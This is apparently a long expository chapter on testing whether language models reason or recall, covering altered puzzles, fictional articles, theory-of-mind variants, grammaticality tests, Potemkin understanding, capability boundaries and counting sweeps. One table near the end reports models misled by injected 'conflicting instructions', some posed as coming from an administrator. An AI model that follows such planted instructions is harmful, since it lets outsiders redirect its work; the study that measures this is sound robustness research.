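Even the best reasoning models' scores fell from about 0.59 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the disguised ones. In earlier results, the gap tended to be wider for languages with more written material, as one would expect if models were using knowledge of the language. The strange spellings may also make the puzzles harder in themselves, as scrambling text does.

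The model still has to solve the disguised puzzles, so 0.48 represents a good deal of reasoning. Results on new puzzles also suggest reasoning. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) tested models on the unseen problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury marked the answers, and one leading model earned the equivalent of a gold medal. It can't have remembered the solutions, though it may have known something about the languages.

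### Real articles and invented ones

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, applied the same idea to ordinary reading. They took the introductions of 100 articles on famous topics, mostly from Wikipedia, and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten fictional versions of each article by replacing its people, places, organisations, numbers and dates. Rules kept each version coherent. For example, if an article gives the number of dead, the number of injured and the total, the new numbers must still add up.

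In one invented article, a country called Velanthor gains its freedom in 1938 and forms a new council in 1949, and the model has to calculate how many years passed between the two events. The answer, 11, differs from the answer for the real country. Other questions have the same answer in both versions. These could include which of two events came first, because the rules keep dates in order. A third group of questions can't be answered from the article, and the model should decline to answer them.

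The table covers the questions that require reasoning. The middle columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from real to invented articles, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant change. The last column measures how often a model's wrong answer about an invented article was the right answer about the real one.

| Model | Answer changes | Answer stays the same | Old answer repeated |
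|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −8.1* | −3.2 | 1.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | −7.8* | −6.0* | 2.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0* | −3.3* | 2.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B | −6.5* | −0.5 | 1.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −8.0* | +0.4 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.6* | −1.6 | 1.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.5* | −4.2* | 2.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −6.6* | +1.5 | 3.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −7.8* | −1.7 | 2.0% |

All nine models did significantly worse when the answer changed, but only three did when it stayed the same. Counting significant results can exaggerate a contrast, since some drops only just miss the threshold, but the sizes of the drops also differed. Every model lost more when the answer changed, with an average loss of 7.2 points, compared with 2.1 points when it stayed the same.

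Recall seems to explain these results better than reading difficulty does. A model that has memorized the real answer will be right about the real article, and also about the altered one if the answer stays the same, but wrong if the answer changes. If invented names and numbers merely made an article harder to read, we would expect similar losses on both kinds of question, because the articles are the same.

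But a model that relied on recall in this way would give the real answer when it failed, and the models seldom did. The percentages in the last column may understate how often failures repeated the real answer, because Tighidet and colleagues average over all questions and count a question that a model never got wrong as zero. Still, each question has only ten invented versions, so each percentage is also an upper limit on the share of all answers that repeated the real one. Repeating the real answer can therefore explain at most 2.0 points of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 7.8-point loss, and no more than about half the loss in any model.

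This doesn't prove that the models didn't use memory on the real articles. When every name is changed, the text may no longer trigger recall of the real answer. A model could answer questions about the Apollo programme from memory, but answer questions about an invented space programme by reading the article, with only ordinary reading mistakes.

Tighidet and colleagues tested this possibility on four models by keeping the real names and changing only the numbers and dates. A model that answers from memory whenever it recognises the topic should repeat many of the old answers. By the same measure, the models did so only 2.0% to 3.2% of the time. They evidently took their answers from the article, even when the topic was familiar.

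Memory may help in a less direct way. A model that has memorized roughly when the Apollo missions took place may detect that it has misread a date, but it can't make this check when the missions are invented. Tighidet and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

The contrast may also have a more ordinary cause. The questions whose answers change differ from the others, and they may depend more on details that a model can easily mix up. Any mistake in the formula that generates a new answer would also lower scores only on the questions whose answers change. People checked the questions closely and rewrote or corrected almost half of the drafts, but Tighidet and colleagues report no test of how well people answer the real and invented versions.

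Across all 12 kinds of question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 95.7% on the real articles and 92.3% on the invented ones. The overall drop is modest, but the error rate rose by more than three-quarters, from 4.3% to 7.7%.

More reasoning did not remove the gap. GPT-OSS-20B lost 3.1 points overall at the lowest of its three reasoning-effort settings and 4.4 at the highest. The gap also did not clearly depend on how often the real names appeared in the training data. Tighidet and colleagues could count these appearances for OLMo-3-7B-Think, and its loss was no larger on articles full of common names than on the rest.

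## When does a failed variant show a missing skill, and when a faulty test?

When a model fails a changed version of a problem, it may lack the skill, or the change may have added a difficulty unrelated to the skill. Psychologists face the same question when they test children, and they distinguish competence (having an ability) from performance (showing it on a particular occasion). This distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky in 1965.

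A test-taker can perform well without the competence being tested, or perform badly despite having it. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) gives the examples of a student who passes by cheating and one who knows the material but fails out of anxiety. Psychologists look for both kinds of mismatch in people, but according to the paper, researchers almost always look only for the first kind in language models. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a case of the second kind, in which a model can't answer in the format a test requires, but the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show the relevant competence.

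A model's defenders can explain away any failure by saying that the test hid the model's competence. This explanation is worth taking seriously only if they name an obstacle, which a tester can then remove to see whether the model succeeds.

### Five ways a variant can mislead

| Problem | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The variant is harder | Boxes of 37, buys 23, gives away 68 | Ask for 37 × 23 − 68 without the story |
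| It is ambiguous | "Mia buys 4 boxes of 6 pens and gives away 5." Five pens, or five boxes? | Ask several people and see whether they agree |
| It needs a second skill | Counting in base eight | Test the second skill alone, or put its result in the question |
| The model refuses or runs out of space | The working reaches the length limit before the answer | Read the responses, count these cases separately, and raise the limit |
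| It trips people too | "Mia gives away all but 5 pens." The answer is 5, but a hasty reader may say 19 | Give people the same question with the same instructions |

Passing a check rules out one explanation for a model's failure, but others may remain. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a reordered alphabet and still failed many letter-string puzzles, so reading the alphabet was not the obstacle, but combining that step with the others may have been.

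Comparing models with people requires similar test conditions. Van Duijn and colleagues note that human participants may get instructions, practice trials and attention checks, while models get the question with no preparation. If many people also fail a variant, a model's failure doesn't show that it lacks a skill people have, though it can still show that the model is unreliable on such questions.

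### The mislabelled bag

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it with a story in which someone has a false belief, like the one about Maxi's chocolate.

In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass false-belief tests. To keep the models from recalling answers, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks (Keller and Eisenmann 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and can't see inside it, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to "chocolate" for what Sam believes is in the bag, and 100% to "popcorn" for what she finds when she opens it. GPT-4 later solved 75% of Kosinski's tasks, about as many as six-year-old children do.

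Kosinski argued that we must either accept that these models have theory of mind or doubt the tests psychologists use on children. But testing with new stories only rules out that a model recalled the exact item. The model could still pass by following a template in which people always believe misleading labels.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed the stories so that following the template would give the wrong answer. The second story in the table is about John, who puts a cat in a basket and leaves. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box and leaves too. The last column shows the probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the original answer about what the character believes.

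| Story | Change | Original answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bag | The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Bag | Sam can't read | 98% |
| Bag | A friend whom Sam believes has told her it holds popcorn | 97% |
| Bag | Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |
| Cat | The containers are transparent | 94% |
| Cat | The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% |
| Cat | Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% |
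| Cat | The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% |

Ullman concluded that GPT-3.5 probably did not have theory of mind. He argued that a few failures can outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised answers and not learned to multiply. His analogy is fair only if the harder item requires only the skill being tested. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 213 × 261 wrong, and the transparent-bag item also requires some knowledge of what people can see.

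The question about Mark avoids this objection because it adds no new facts about objects or eyesight. It has a smaller flaw, though, because the story ends with the statement that neither man knows what happened while they were away, which may suggest that Mark is mistaken too.

Wording also affected the transparent-bag result. When the prompt asked what Sam loves eating, given that she is delighted with the bag, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of Ullman's paper reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space in the prompt.

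### One inference at a time

The failure with transparent containers had at least two possible explanations. The model might have only a template for false-belief stories, or it might be able to reason about beliefs but miss something about transparency. Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) tested these explanations in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by changing one thing at a time.

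In one story, Anna finds a transparent container of ice cream labelled "jam". She reads the label and is delighted, and the model has to choose which of the two she loves eating. The right answer is ice cream, but the model has to infer that Anna can see through the container, looks at it when she reads the label, and recognises what she sees. Pi and colleagues wrote these inferences into the story and collected 20 answers to each version of 14 stories.

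| Added to the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside | 19% | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37% | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 33% | 36% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what is inside | 54% | 90% |
| She reads, looks, and recognises what the label says | – | 27% |
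| She reads, looks, and visualises what is inside | – | 56% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the models were not merely confused by the original version. They consistently chose the label.

Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so GPT-4 probably did not fail because it misunderstood the word. Saying that Anna looks at the container nearly doubled GPT-4's score. Whether she looked or read first hardly mattered, so the score probably did not rise only because the story mentioned the contents last. Saying that she recognises what is inside produced the largest gain.

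That sentence also made the story longer and mentioned Anna's mind, and either change might have raised the score, so Pi and colleagues added the last two versions as controls. The sentence about recognising the label adds about the same amount of text, and the one about visualising the contents also refers to a mental state. Both raised GPT-4's score, but by much less. The researchers could not run these controls on GPT-3.5 because the version they had used was no longer available.

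Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 does more than match surface patterns but falls short of robust human theory of mind. The results narrow the failure to a missing step between looking at something and recognising it, but they do not rule out a shortcut. The model could be answering according to the last thing Anna is described as taking in, which would give ice cream when she recognises the contents and jam when she recognises the label. The researchers reversed the order only for looking, so a story in which Anna recognises the ice cream first and reads the label afterwards would be a good test.

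Researchers also disagree about whether the missing step is part of theory of mind. Keller and Eisenmann attribute many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. Pi and colleagues reply, in effect, that knowing what people learn by looking is a crucial part of theory of mind. The answer depends on which skill the model is claimed to have. GPT-4 did well at working out what Anna wants when the story said what she had recognised, but badly when it had to rely on the scene.

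### What do these tests measure?

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that the dispute persisted partly because researchers were asking different questions. Those who reported success mostly asked whether models give the same answers as people, while those who altered the stories wanted to know whether models reach the answers in the same way.

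They also list ways a test can mislead. Suppose Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model may correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would expose this.

Other tests may make models fail for reasons unrelated to the skill being tested. In one story, a hard drive contains audio files, "yet, confusingly," its label says "video files". A computer engineer's boss tells her to ignore the label. The official answer is that she believes her boss, but the word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused. A child watching puppets act out the scene wouldn't get that clue.

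In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues found that people also did worse on stories with the kind of changes Ullman had called trivial. The models still did significantly worse than people, so the added difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole failure. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend that testers state what each task demands besides the skill being tested, add a control for each demand, and measure how well people do instead of assuming they would get everything right.

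One common control is a true-belief story, in which the character knows about the change. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to check basic comprehension. A model that passes this control but fails the false-belief version probably followed the story but had trouble with the character's false belief. Failing the control is harder to interpret, because the model may have misunderstood the story or may apply the false-belief template everywhere.

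Later models do much better on new versions of Ullman's changes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, wrote two new stories for each of seven changes. Four reasoning models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, solved most of them. But on the stories where someone moves an object between transparent containers, GPT-5 got half marks and the other three got none. All four scored zero when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

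Three of the four models had got full marks for both stories about a transparent package with a misleading label, and the fourth had for one of them, so all four could sometimes infer that people see through transparent objects. De Haan and colleagues suggest that the remaining stories are easy only for someone who can picture the scene. The question may also be faulty. In one story, Adu leaves a flower on a chest, and Lin moves it to a suitcase while Adu is out. Claude predicted that Adu would look for it on the chest. A person might say the same, since Adu expects it there and may look there first. De Haan and colleagues tested only models, but asking people the same question would be an easy way to check.

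With reasoning switched off, Claude also failed an item in which Jake fills a shoe box with toys and labels it "nike shoes". It answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, but corrected itself when the researchers asked "Why?" They take this as a sign that the model could solve the problem but did not do so reliably. However, the question may have hinted that the answer was wrong. Asking "Why?" after right answers too would show how often the model changes those.

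A model may also pass a false-belief test without any process specific to beliefs. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, found internal evidence that models solve false-belief stories partly with general mechanisms that they also use to answer questions about outdated photographs.

### Asking a model or reading its probabilities

In a similar dispute about grammar, researchers used the same sentences but obtained the models' answers in different ways, and they reached opposite conclusions.

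In 2023 Vittoria Dentella, Fritz Günther and Evelina Leivada asked several models whether each of 80 English sentences was grammatically correct. The models tended to say yes whether or not the sentence was correct, and the researchers concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, objected that this question also tests a second skill, understanding the term "grammatically correct". They paired each sentence with a near-copy that differed only in the relevant grammatical feature, then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two. Two versions of GPT-3 gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability nearly every time for almost every construction. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside one another,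 where people's accuracy was only 47%.

When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues instead asked the models the exact question people had seen, the two GPT-3 models scored near chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people.

The answer key was also debatable. It marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues left out the GPT-3 models' replies that were neither of the two permitted letters, about 4% of the total. Dentella and her colleagues objected that such replies should count as errors. This choice matters little for models already near chance.

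A more serious objection was that people can judge a sentence without seeing a second one. The critics argued that if probability reflected grammar, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For the two GPT-3 models, they found that even the best threshold classified only about 60% of the sentences correctly.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why the same model can do well on pairs and badly with a threshold. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability of the message, *ε* the small chance of a grammatical error, and *K* the number of different errors possible. In a simplified version of their theory:

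- the grammatical sentence has probability *P*(*m*)(1 − *ε*);
- a version with one particular error has probability *P*(*m*)(1 − *ε*)*ε*/*K*.

Dividing the first by the second gives *K*/*ε*. The message cancels out, so comparing the two sentences isolates the effect of grammar. This doesn't work when the messages differ. For example, "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, and "He went to the store herself" is not. Suppose *K*/*ε* is 1,000, but messages about "he" are 10,000 times as common as messages about Cordelia. The ungrammatical sentence will then be ten times as probable, even though the model is sensitive to the error.

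The poor result with a threshold is therefore weak evidence against grammatical knowledge. A good result on pairs doesn't prove that a model has learned a general rule, since it may assign higher probability to word sequences that were common in its training data. Comparing raw probabilities can also underestimate a model's grammatical knowledge. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) compared nine methods in English and Chinese. Two methods that put the sentences in a template or a prompt beat the usual comparison of raw probabilities, and each worked best on different kinds of grammar.

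Both sides can be right about the GPT-3 models because they tested different claims. The models were useless for telling someone whether a sentence was correct, even though they had learned a good deal about which sentences are correct.

### Knowing the definition but misapplying it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, studied models that can explain a concept but can't use it. They named the problem after Potemkin villages, which were only façades. In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

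"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Some small set of questions, called a keystone, is therefore enough to show that a person understands a concept. A model has Potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets some other use of the concept wrong.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They used definitions as "keystones", the questions meant to show whether a model understands a concept. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When they had defined a concept correctly, their "potemkin rate", a measure of failure to apply the concept, was 55% for classifying examples, 40% for producing them and 40% for editing them.

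The models got about 28% of the classifications wrong, which Mancoridis and colleagues report as 55%. Classification was a yes-or-no task, so they doubled the share of wrong answers to make guessing score 100%. The other two rates are not doubled, so the three numbers are not directly comparable.

The study also has no measured human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, but students often memorise definitions they can't apply. Their formal definition of Potemkin understanding is very strict. A single error is enough to meet it, so someone who understands haikus but once miscounts the syllables would have Potemkin understanding too.

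Some tasks also require a second skill. A model that works with text has to know how words sound before it can write a rhyme. GPT-4o could apparently judge the rhyme afterwards, so it may have failed at planning the line rather than at understanding rhyme.

In a second experiment, each model wrote questions, answered them and graded its answers. Mancoridis and colleagues treat the disagreements between a model's answers and its grades as a lower bound on misunderstanding. They reason that if a model grades its own answer as incorrect, either the answer or the grade is wrong, and either error shows that the model misunderstands the concept. But a model may also make a careless error about a concept it understands, so the number isn't a true lower bound.

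The results still show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept. To show that the models' misunderstandings are unlike any a person would have, researchers would also have to test people on the same tasks.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Success on a test can also be misleading. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using the coloured-grid puzzles that their co-author Mitchell discusses in her essay. NeurIPS accepted the paper for its 2026 conference.

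Each of the 480 puzzles shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to apply the same change to a new grid. The researchers also asked for the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers and could run code. People, who saw the grids as pictures, solved 73%.

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead listed the least frequent colours in order of their code numbers and chose the second. This gave the right answer only because of how the colours happened to be numbered. Renumbering them could make Claude's rule fail without affecting the intended one.

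About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% or so of people's right answers. If all of those rules had been unintended, the human share would be about 26%. People also never saw the colour codes, so they could not have used Claude's shortcut.

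The rule a model states may not be the one it used to solve the puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that the grids followed from the stated rules in over 90% of the cases they examined. But when they ran a sample of puzzles three times, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only about 55% of the time. A single explanation therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model will solve the same puzzle next time.

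When the puzzles were presented as pictures instead of numbers, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule, rather than overstating it. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the right grid for 6% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 24%. For o3, the figures were 29% and 40%.

In a follow-up, *PotARCin* (2026), Beger, Yi and Mitchell test each rule in five ways, one of which requires the model to write the rule as a working program. As with contrast sets, passing all five is harder than passing one, so they compare the results with those from the same number of tests of a single kind.

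## How does one find where a capability stops?

A model that solves the pen problem would probably still solve it if Mia made five purchases. With enough purchases it will start to make mistakes, and with many more it will nearly always fail. The capability boundary is the region where success falls from reliable to unreliable. A contrast set tests only a few close variants of one item, so finding a boundary requires varying one setting, such as the number of purchases, across its whole range.

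A capability boundary, like any capability claim, holds only under stated conditions. *Stop Before You Fail* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) defines the boundary for a fixed test setup as the observed separation between the questions a model eventually solves and those it doesn't.

### Sweeping one setting

To find a boundary, a tester can proceed as follows.

1. Choose a setting that has a number and should make the task harder, such as how many purchases Mia makes.
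2. Test widely spaced values, such as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, until the model nearly always fails.
3. Use several different items at each value, so that one odd item or lucky answer doesn't decide the result.
4. Fit a curve that gives the probability of success at every value.
5. Test more values where the curve falls, and fit it again.

The usual choice is a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

*P*(*L*) = 1/(1 + e^((*L* − *m*)/*s*)).

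*P*(*L*) is the probability of success at length *L*, *m* is the length at which it is 50%, and the scale *s* sets how gradually it falls. Rearranging the formula gives *L* = *m* − *s* × ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)). Suppose *m* is 50 and *s* is 5. For 99% success, ln(0.99/0.01) is about 4.6, so *L* is about 50 − 5 × 4.6, or 27.

| Success required | Greatest length that meets it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50 |
| 80% | 43 |
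| 90% | 39 |
| 95% | 35 |
| 99% | 27 |

This model can handle up to 50 steps or up to 27, depending on the threshold for success. A claim about its limit is incomplete without that threshold, because a reader who doesn't know it may expect nearly twice as much as the model can reliably do.

Answers near the middle of the fall are the most useful for locating it. The information an answer gives about *m* is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), which is 0.25 at the 50% point and about 0.01 at the 99% point, so an answer in the middle is about 25 times as informative. If the scale is known, 100 answers there are enough to estimate *m* with a standard error of about one step.

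The 99% point is much harder to check. At length 27, a model with a true success rate of 99% would answer 20 items in a row correctly 82% of the time, but a model with a rate of 95% would also do so 36% of the time. In practice, the 99% figure usually comes from the shape of the curve. The simple logistic curve assumes that success approaches 100% on short tasks, but a model that fails 2% of even the shortest tasks never reaches 99% at any length, and detecting this takes a large number of easy items.

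### Two settings at once

Suppose the tester also varies how many digits the numbers have. Let *x* be the number of purchases beyond the easiest version and *y* the number of extra digits. A simple model of success is

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* − *bx* − *cy* − *dxy*.

The last term is the interaction, which makes extra digits more harmful when there are more purchases. If a tester varies one setting at a time, starting from the easiest version, either *x* or *y* is always zero. That makes *xy* zero in every test, so the results contain no information about *d*.

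If *a* = 5, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, the separate sweeps reach their 50% points at ten extra purchases and five extra digits. An item with four extra purchases and two extra digits is less than halfway to each 50% point. The model succeeds on 73% of such items if *d* is zero, but on only 20% if *d* is 0.3, and the separate sweeps look the same in both cases.

The tester has to try combinations of the two settings to detect the interaction. Five values of each setting make 25 combinations, which at 20 answers each require 500 answers. A quick first pass can show which combinations are so easy or so hard that they need fewer. The boundary is then a limit on one setting for each value of the other.

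### How far can a model count?

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested 205 models by varying one setting, the length of a row of identical letters such as "a, a, a". They asked each model how many letters there were, starting with one letter and adding one each time. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single number, which counted as right only if it was exact. Some models can run with reasoning on or off, so there were 296 sweeps through the lengths.

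Each sweep tested each length only once and relied on neighbouring lengths in place of repeats. Instead of a logistic curve, Dai and Fan fitted two success rates, *p*₁ up to some length and *p*₂ beyond it, with *p*₁ above one half and *p*₂ below. Suppose a model answers *n* lengths. For a cut after the *k*-th length, with *c*₁ right answers before it and *c*₂ after, the fit is

*c*₁ ln *p*₁ + (*k* − *c*₁) ln(1 − *p*₁) + *c*₂ ln *p*₂ + (*n* − *k* − *c*₂) ln(1 − *p*₂),

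where *p*₁ = *c*₁/*k* and *p*₂ = *c*₂/(*n* − *k*). The cut with the highest value is the model's counting capacity. Dai and Fan accept it only if it beats a single success rate by more than ln *n*. For example, if a model gets 48 of the first 50 lengths right and one of the next ten, a cut at 50 scores −11.6 and a single rate scores −28.6. The difference of about 17 easily exceeds ln 60, which is about 4.1.

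The first wrong answer is a poor marker of where the capability stops, because in 284 of the 296 sweeps the model later gave an exact answer to a longer row. A first mistake is usually an isolated slip, and testing more often would tend to make it appear earlier.

Every model whose limit the sweep could establish lost count well before the maximum length of 3,000. The median capacity was 50 letters, and the highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. Some sweeps give only lower bounds because the model ran out of output space before it clearly failed.

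Dai and Fan report that median capacity rose 1.6-fold, from 35 for models from 2023 to 56 for models from 2026, while the amount of text that models can take in grew about 80-fold. The 2023 group contains only four models. Median capacity has doubled since 2024, when it was 27 across 22 models.

Claude Fable 5's success rate fell abruptly, from 80% at 313 letters to 20% at 345. In the models that Dai and Fan scanned repeatedly, the drop from 80% to 20% typically spanned about a tenth of the model's capacity, though in GPT-5.6 Sol it spanned 43%. The evidence that these drops are abrupt comes from pooling repeated scans, because the two-rate fit assumes a sudden drop and so can't show that one occurred.

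Five repeat scans of the region around the boundary gave similar results, with standard deviations between 0.7% and 6% of capacity in nine models. Scans that started from short rows varied more, and one could differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%, so a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that their capacities differ.

### What moves the counting boundary

Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 when commas separated the letters but only to 19 when section signs (§) did. Llama 4 Maverick counted to 55 with "a" and to 5 with "aa". A model that counted abstract items would count equally far with any symbol, so these models don't have a fully general counting skill even at short lengths.

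Dai and Fan tested 16 models with 11 combinations of symbol and separator to see how much capacity depends on the model. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, with a 95% interval from 50% to 88%. The choice of symbols accounted for 6%, and interactions and chance accounted for the rest. The models ranked in much the same order across the combinations.

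The model's 77% share is large partly because the 16 models ranged from very poor counters to very good ones. Among six open-weight models with similar capacities, the model accounted for 39% and the symbols for 30%. The choice of separator can therefore determine which of two models of similar ability seems to count further.

Across 77 pairs of sweeps with reasoning on and off, the median change in capacity was zero, although individual models gained or lost a lot. The reasoning versions typically produced 224 times as much text. Dai and Fan suggest that written notes don't help because the letters are identical, so a model can't tie the note "20 so far" to a particular place in the row. A person would cross the letters off. A model could try copying the row in numbered groups, but the two models Dai and Fan asked to copy rows made errors after a few hundred letters.

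They also tested whether a second task affected counting capacity. Claude Sonnet 5's capacity fell to 67% of its usual value when it had to follow a long chain of links before counting, while control text of similar length lowered it by 10% at most. Testing counting alone would have missed this. Gemini 3.7 Flash showed no such effect from the chain, and the task that did lower its capacity did not clearly lower it more than the control text did.

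### Does counting predict success on long tasks?

The sweeps measure whether a model can count identical symbols without tools. A model that can run code could count them with a one-line program, so the boundary is a poor guide to how many symbols it can count.

Dai and Fan are interested in counting because they think it may measure a broader ability they call task modelling, which means keeping a running summary that changes at every step and does not appear in any single place in the text. They hypothesise that long projects depend on this ability, but state that they have not shown counting to be necessary or sufficient for such work.

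The main evidence is a correlation between counting capacity and the length of task a model can complete, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures by the time a skilled person needs. Among 24 models, the correlation was 0.74 after Dai and Fan controlled for general ability. They found this correlation by screening 66 benchmarks, and it remained significant after a correction for that search. But when they used counting capacity to help predict METR results for models from developers left out of the fit, the improvement was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

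Another result suggests a limit to the hypothesis. Turning reasoning on raised the median model's boundary 4.6-fold on a task about tracking objects as they swap places, but hardly changed its counting capacity. The objects have names, so a model can write down where each one is. Agents doing real work also keep notes, and Dai and Fan acknowledge that it is unclear why an ability that works without notes should limit these agents.

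Claude Opus 4.6 counted to about 620, while the later Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 all stopped between 109 and 179. If the hypothesis is right, the later models should struggle with long tasks that Opus 4.6 can do. Giving all four models the same long tasks would test this more directly than another correlation.

### The collapse point

Some changes to a problem have no natural length. Golsefid sorted altered school mathematics problems into five levels of severity and looked for each model's collapse point, the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on unchanged problems. The table gives the level for each type of change.

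| Type of change | o4-mini | gemini-2.5-flash | gpt-4o-mini | phi4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase or layout | None | None | None | None |
| Typos and similar noise | None | None | None | 2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | 1 | None |
| Extra background | None | None | 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable questions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

The conflicting instructions ranged from a mild suggestion to a message presented as coming from an administrator. At level 2, a hint to use the wrong operation was enough to make gpt-4o-mini's performance fall sharply.

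Because the threshold is relative, it measures how much accuracy a model loses, not how useful the model still is. The strongest model, o4-mini, solved 98% of the unchanged problems and counts as collapsed at 78%. The weakest, phi4-mini, solved 72% and doesn't count as collapsed until it falls to 58%. The collapse point also depends on the first level where accuracy falls below the threshold, so one unusually low score can determine it. Measuring counting capacity by the first wrong answer has the same problem, since the error may be an isolated slip.

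The levels for unanswerable questions are different kinds of question, not increasing amounts of one quantity. Level 3 questions are about values nobody can know yet, and level 5 questions rest on an impossible premise. Reordering the levels would change the collapse points even if the models stayed the same.

The questions with impossible premises also distort the overall curve. When Golsefid averaged across all types of change, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on unchanged problems to 65% at level 5. Much of this drop comes from the impossible premises, which o4-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and gpt-4o-mini recognised only 7% to 8% of the time. The four models tested are too few and too old to show where current models' accuracy collapses.

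### The "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple used sweeps to argue in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models have a basic limitation. They chose four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for intermediate moves and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves.

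"The Illusion of Thinking" tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on puzzles of different sizes, collecting 25 answers per size and checking every move with a program. On small puzzles, models without reasoning did at least as well as reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles. On large ones, every model's accuracy fell to zero, and near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room to write more. Including a step-by-step solution method in the prompt didn't help.

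*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that the test measured the ability to write out very long lists. A Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks has 32,767 moves. When the models could instead write a short program that prints the moves, they did so with very high accuracy. This test was preliminary, and the models may have recalled a program, since programs for the puzzle are common in textbooks. The *Comment* also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move is easy to work out.

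*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that some of the items had no solution. In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents share a boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. Under this rule, a boat for three people can't take six or more pairs across, so every model was bound to score zero on those items.

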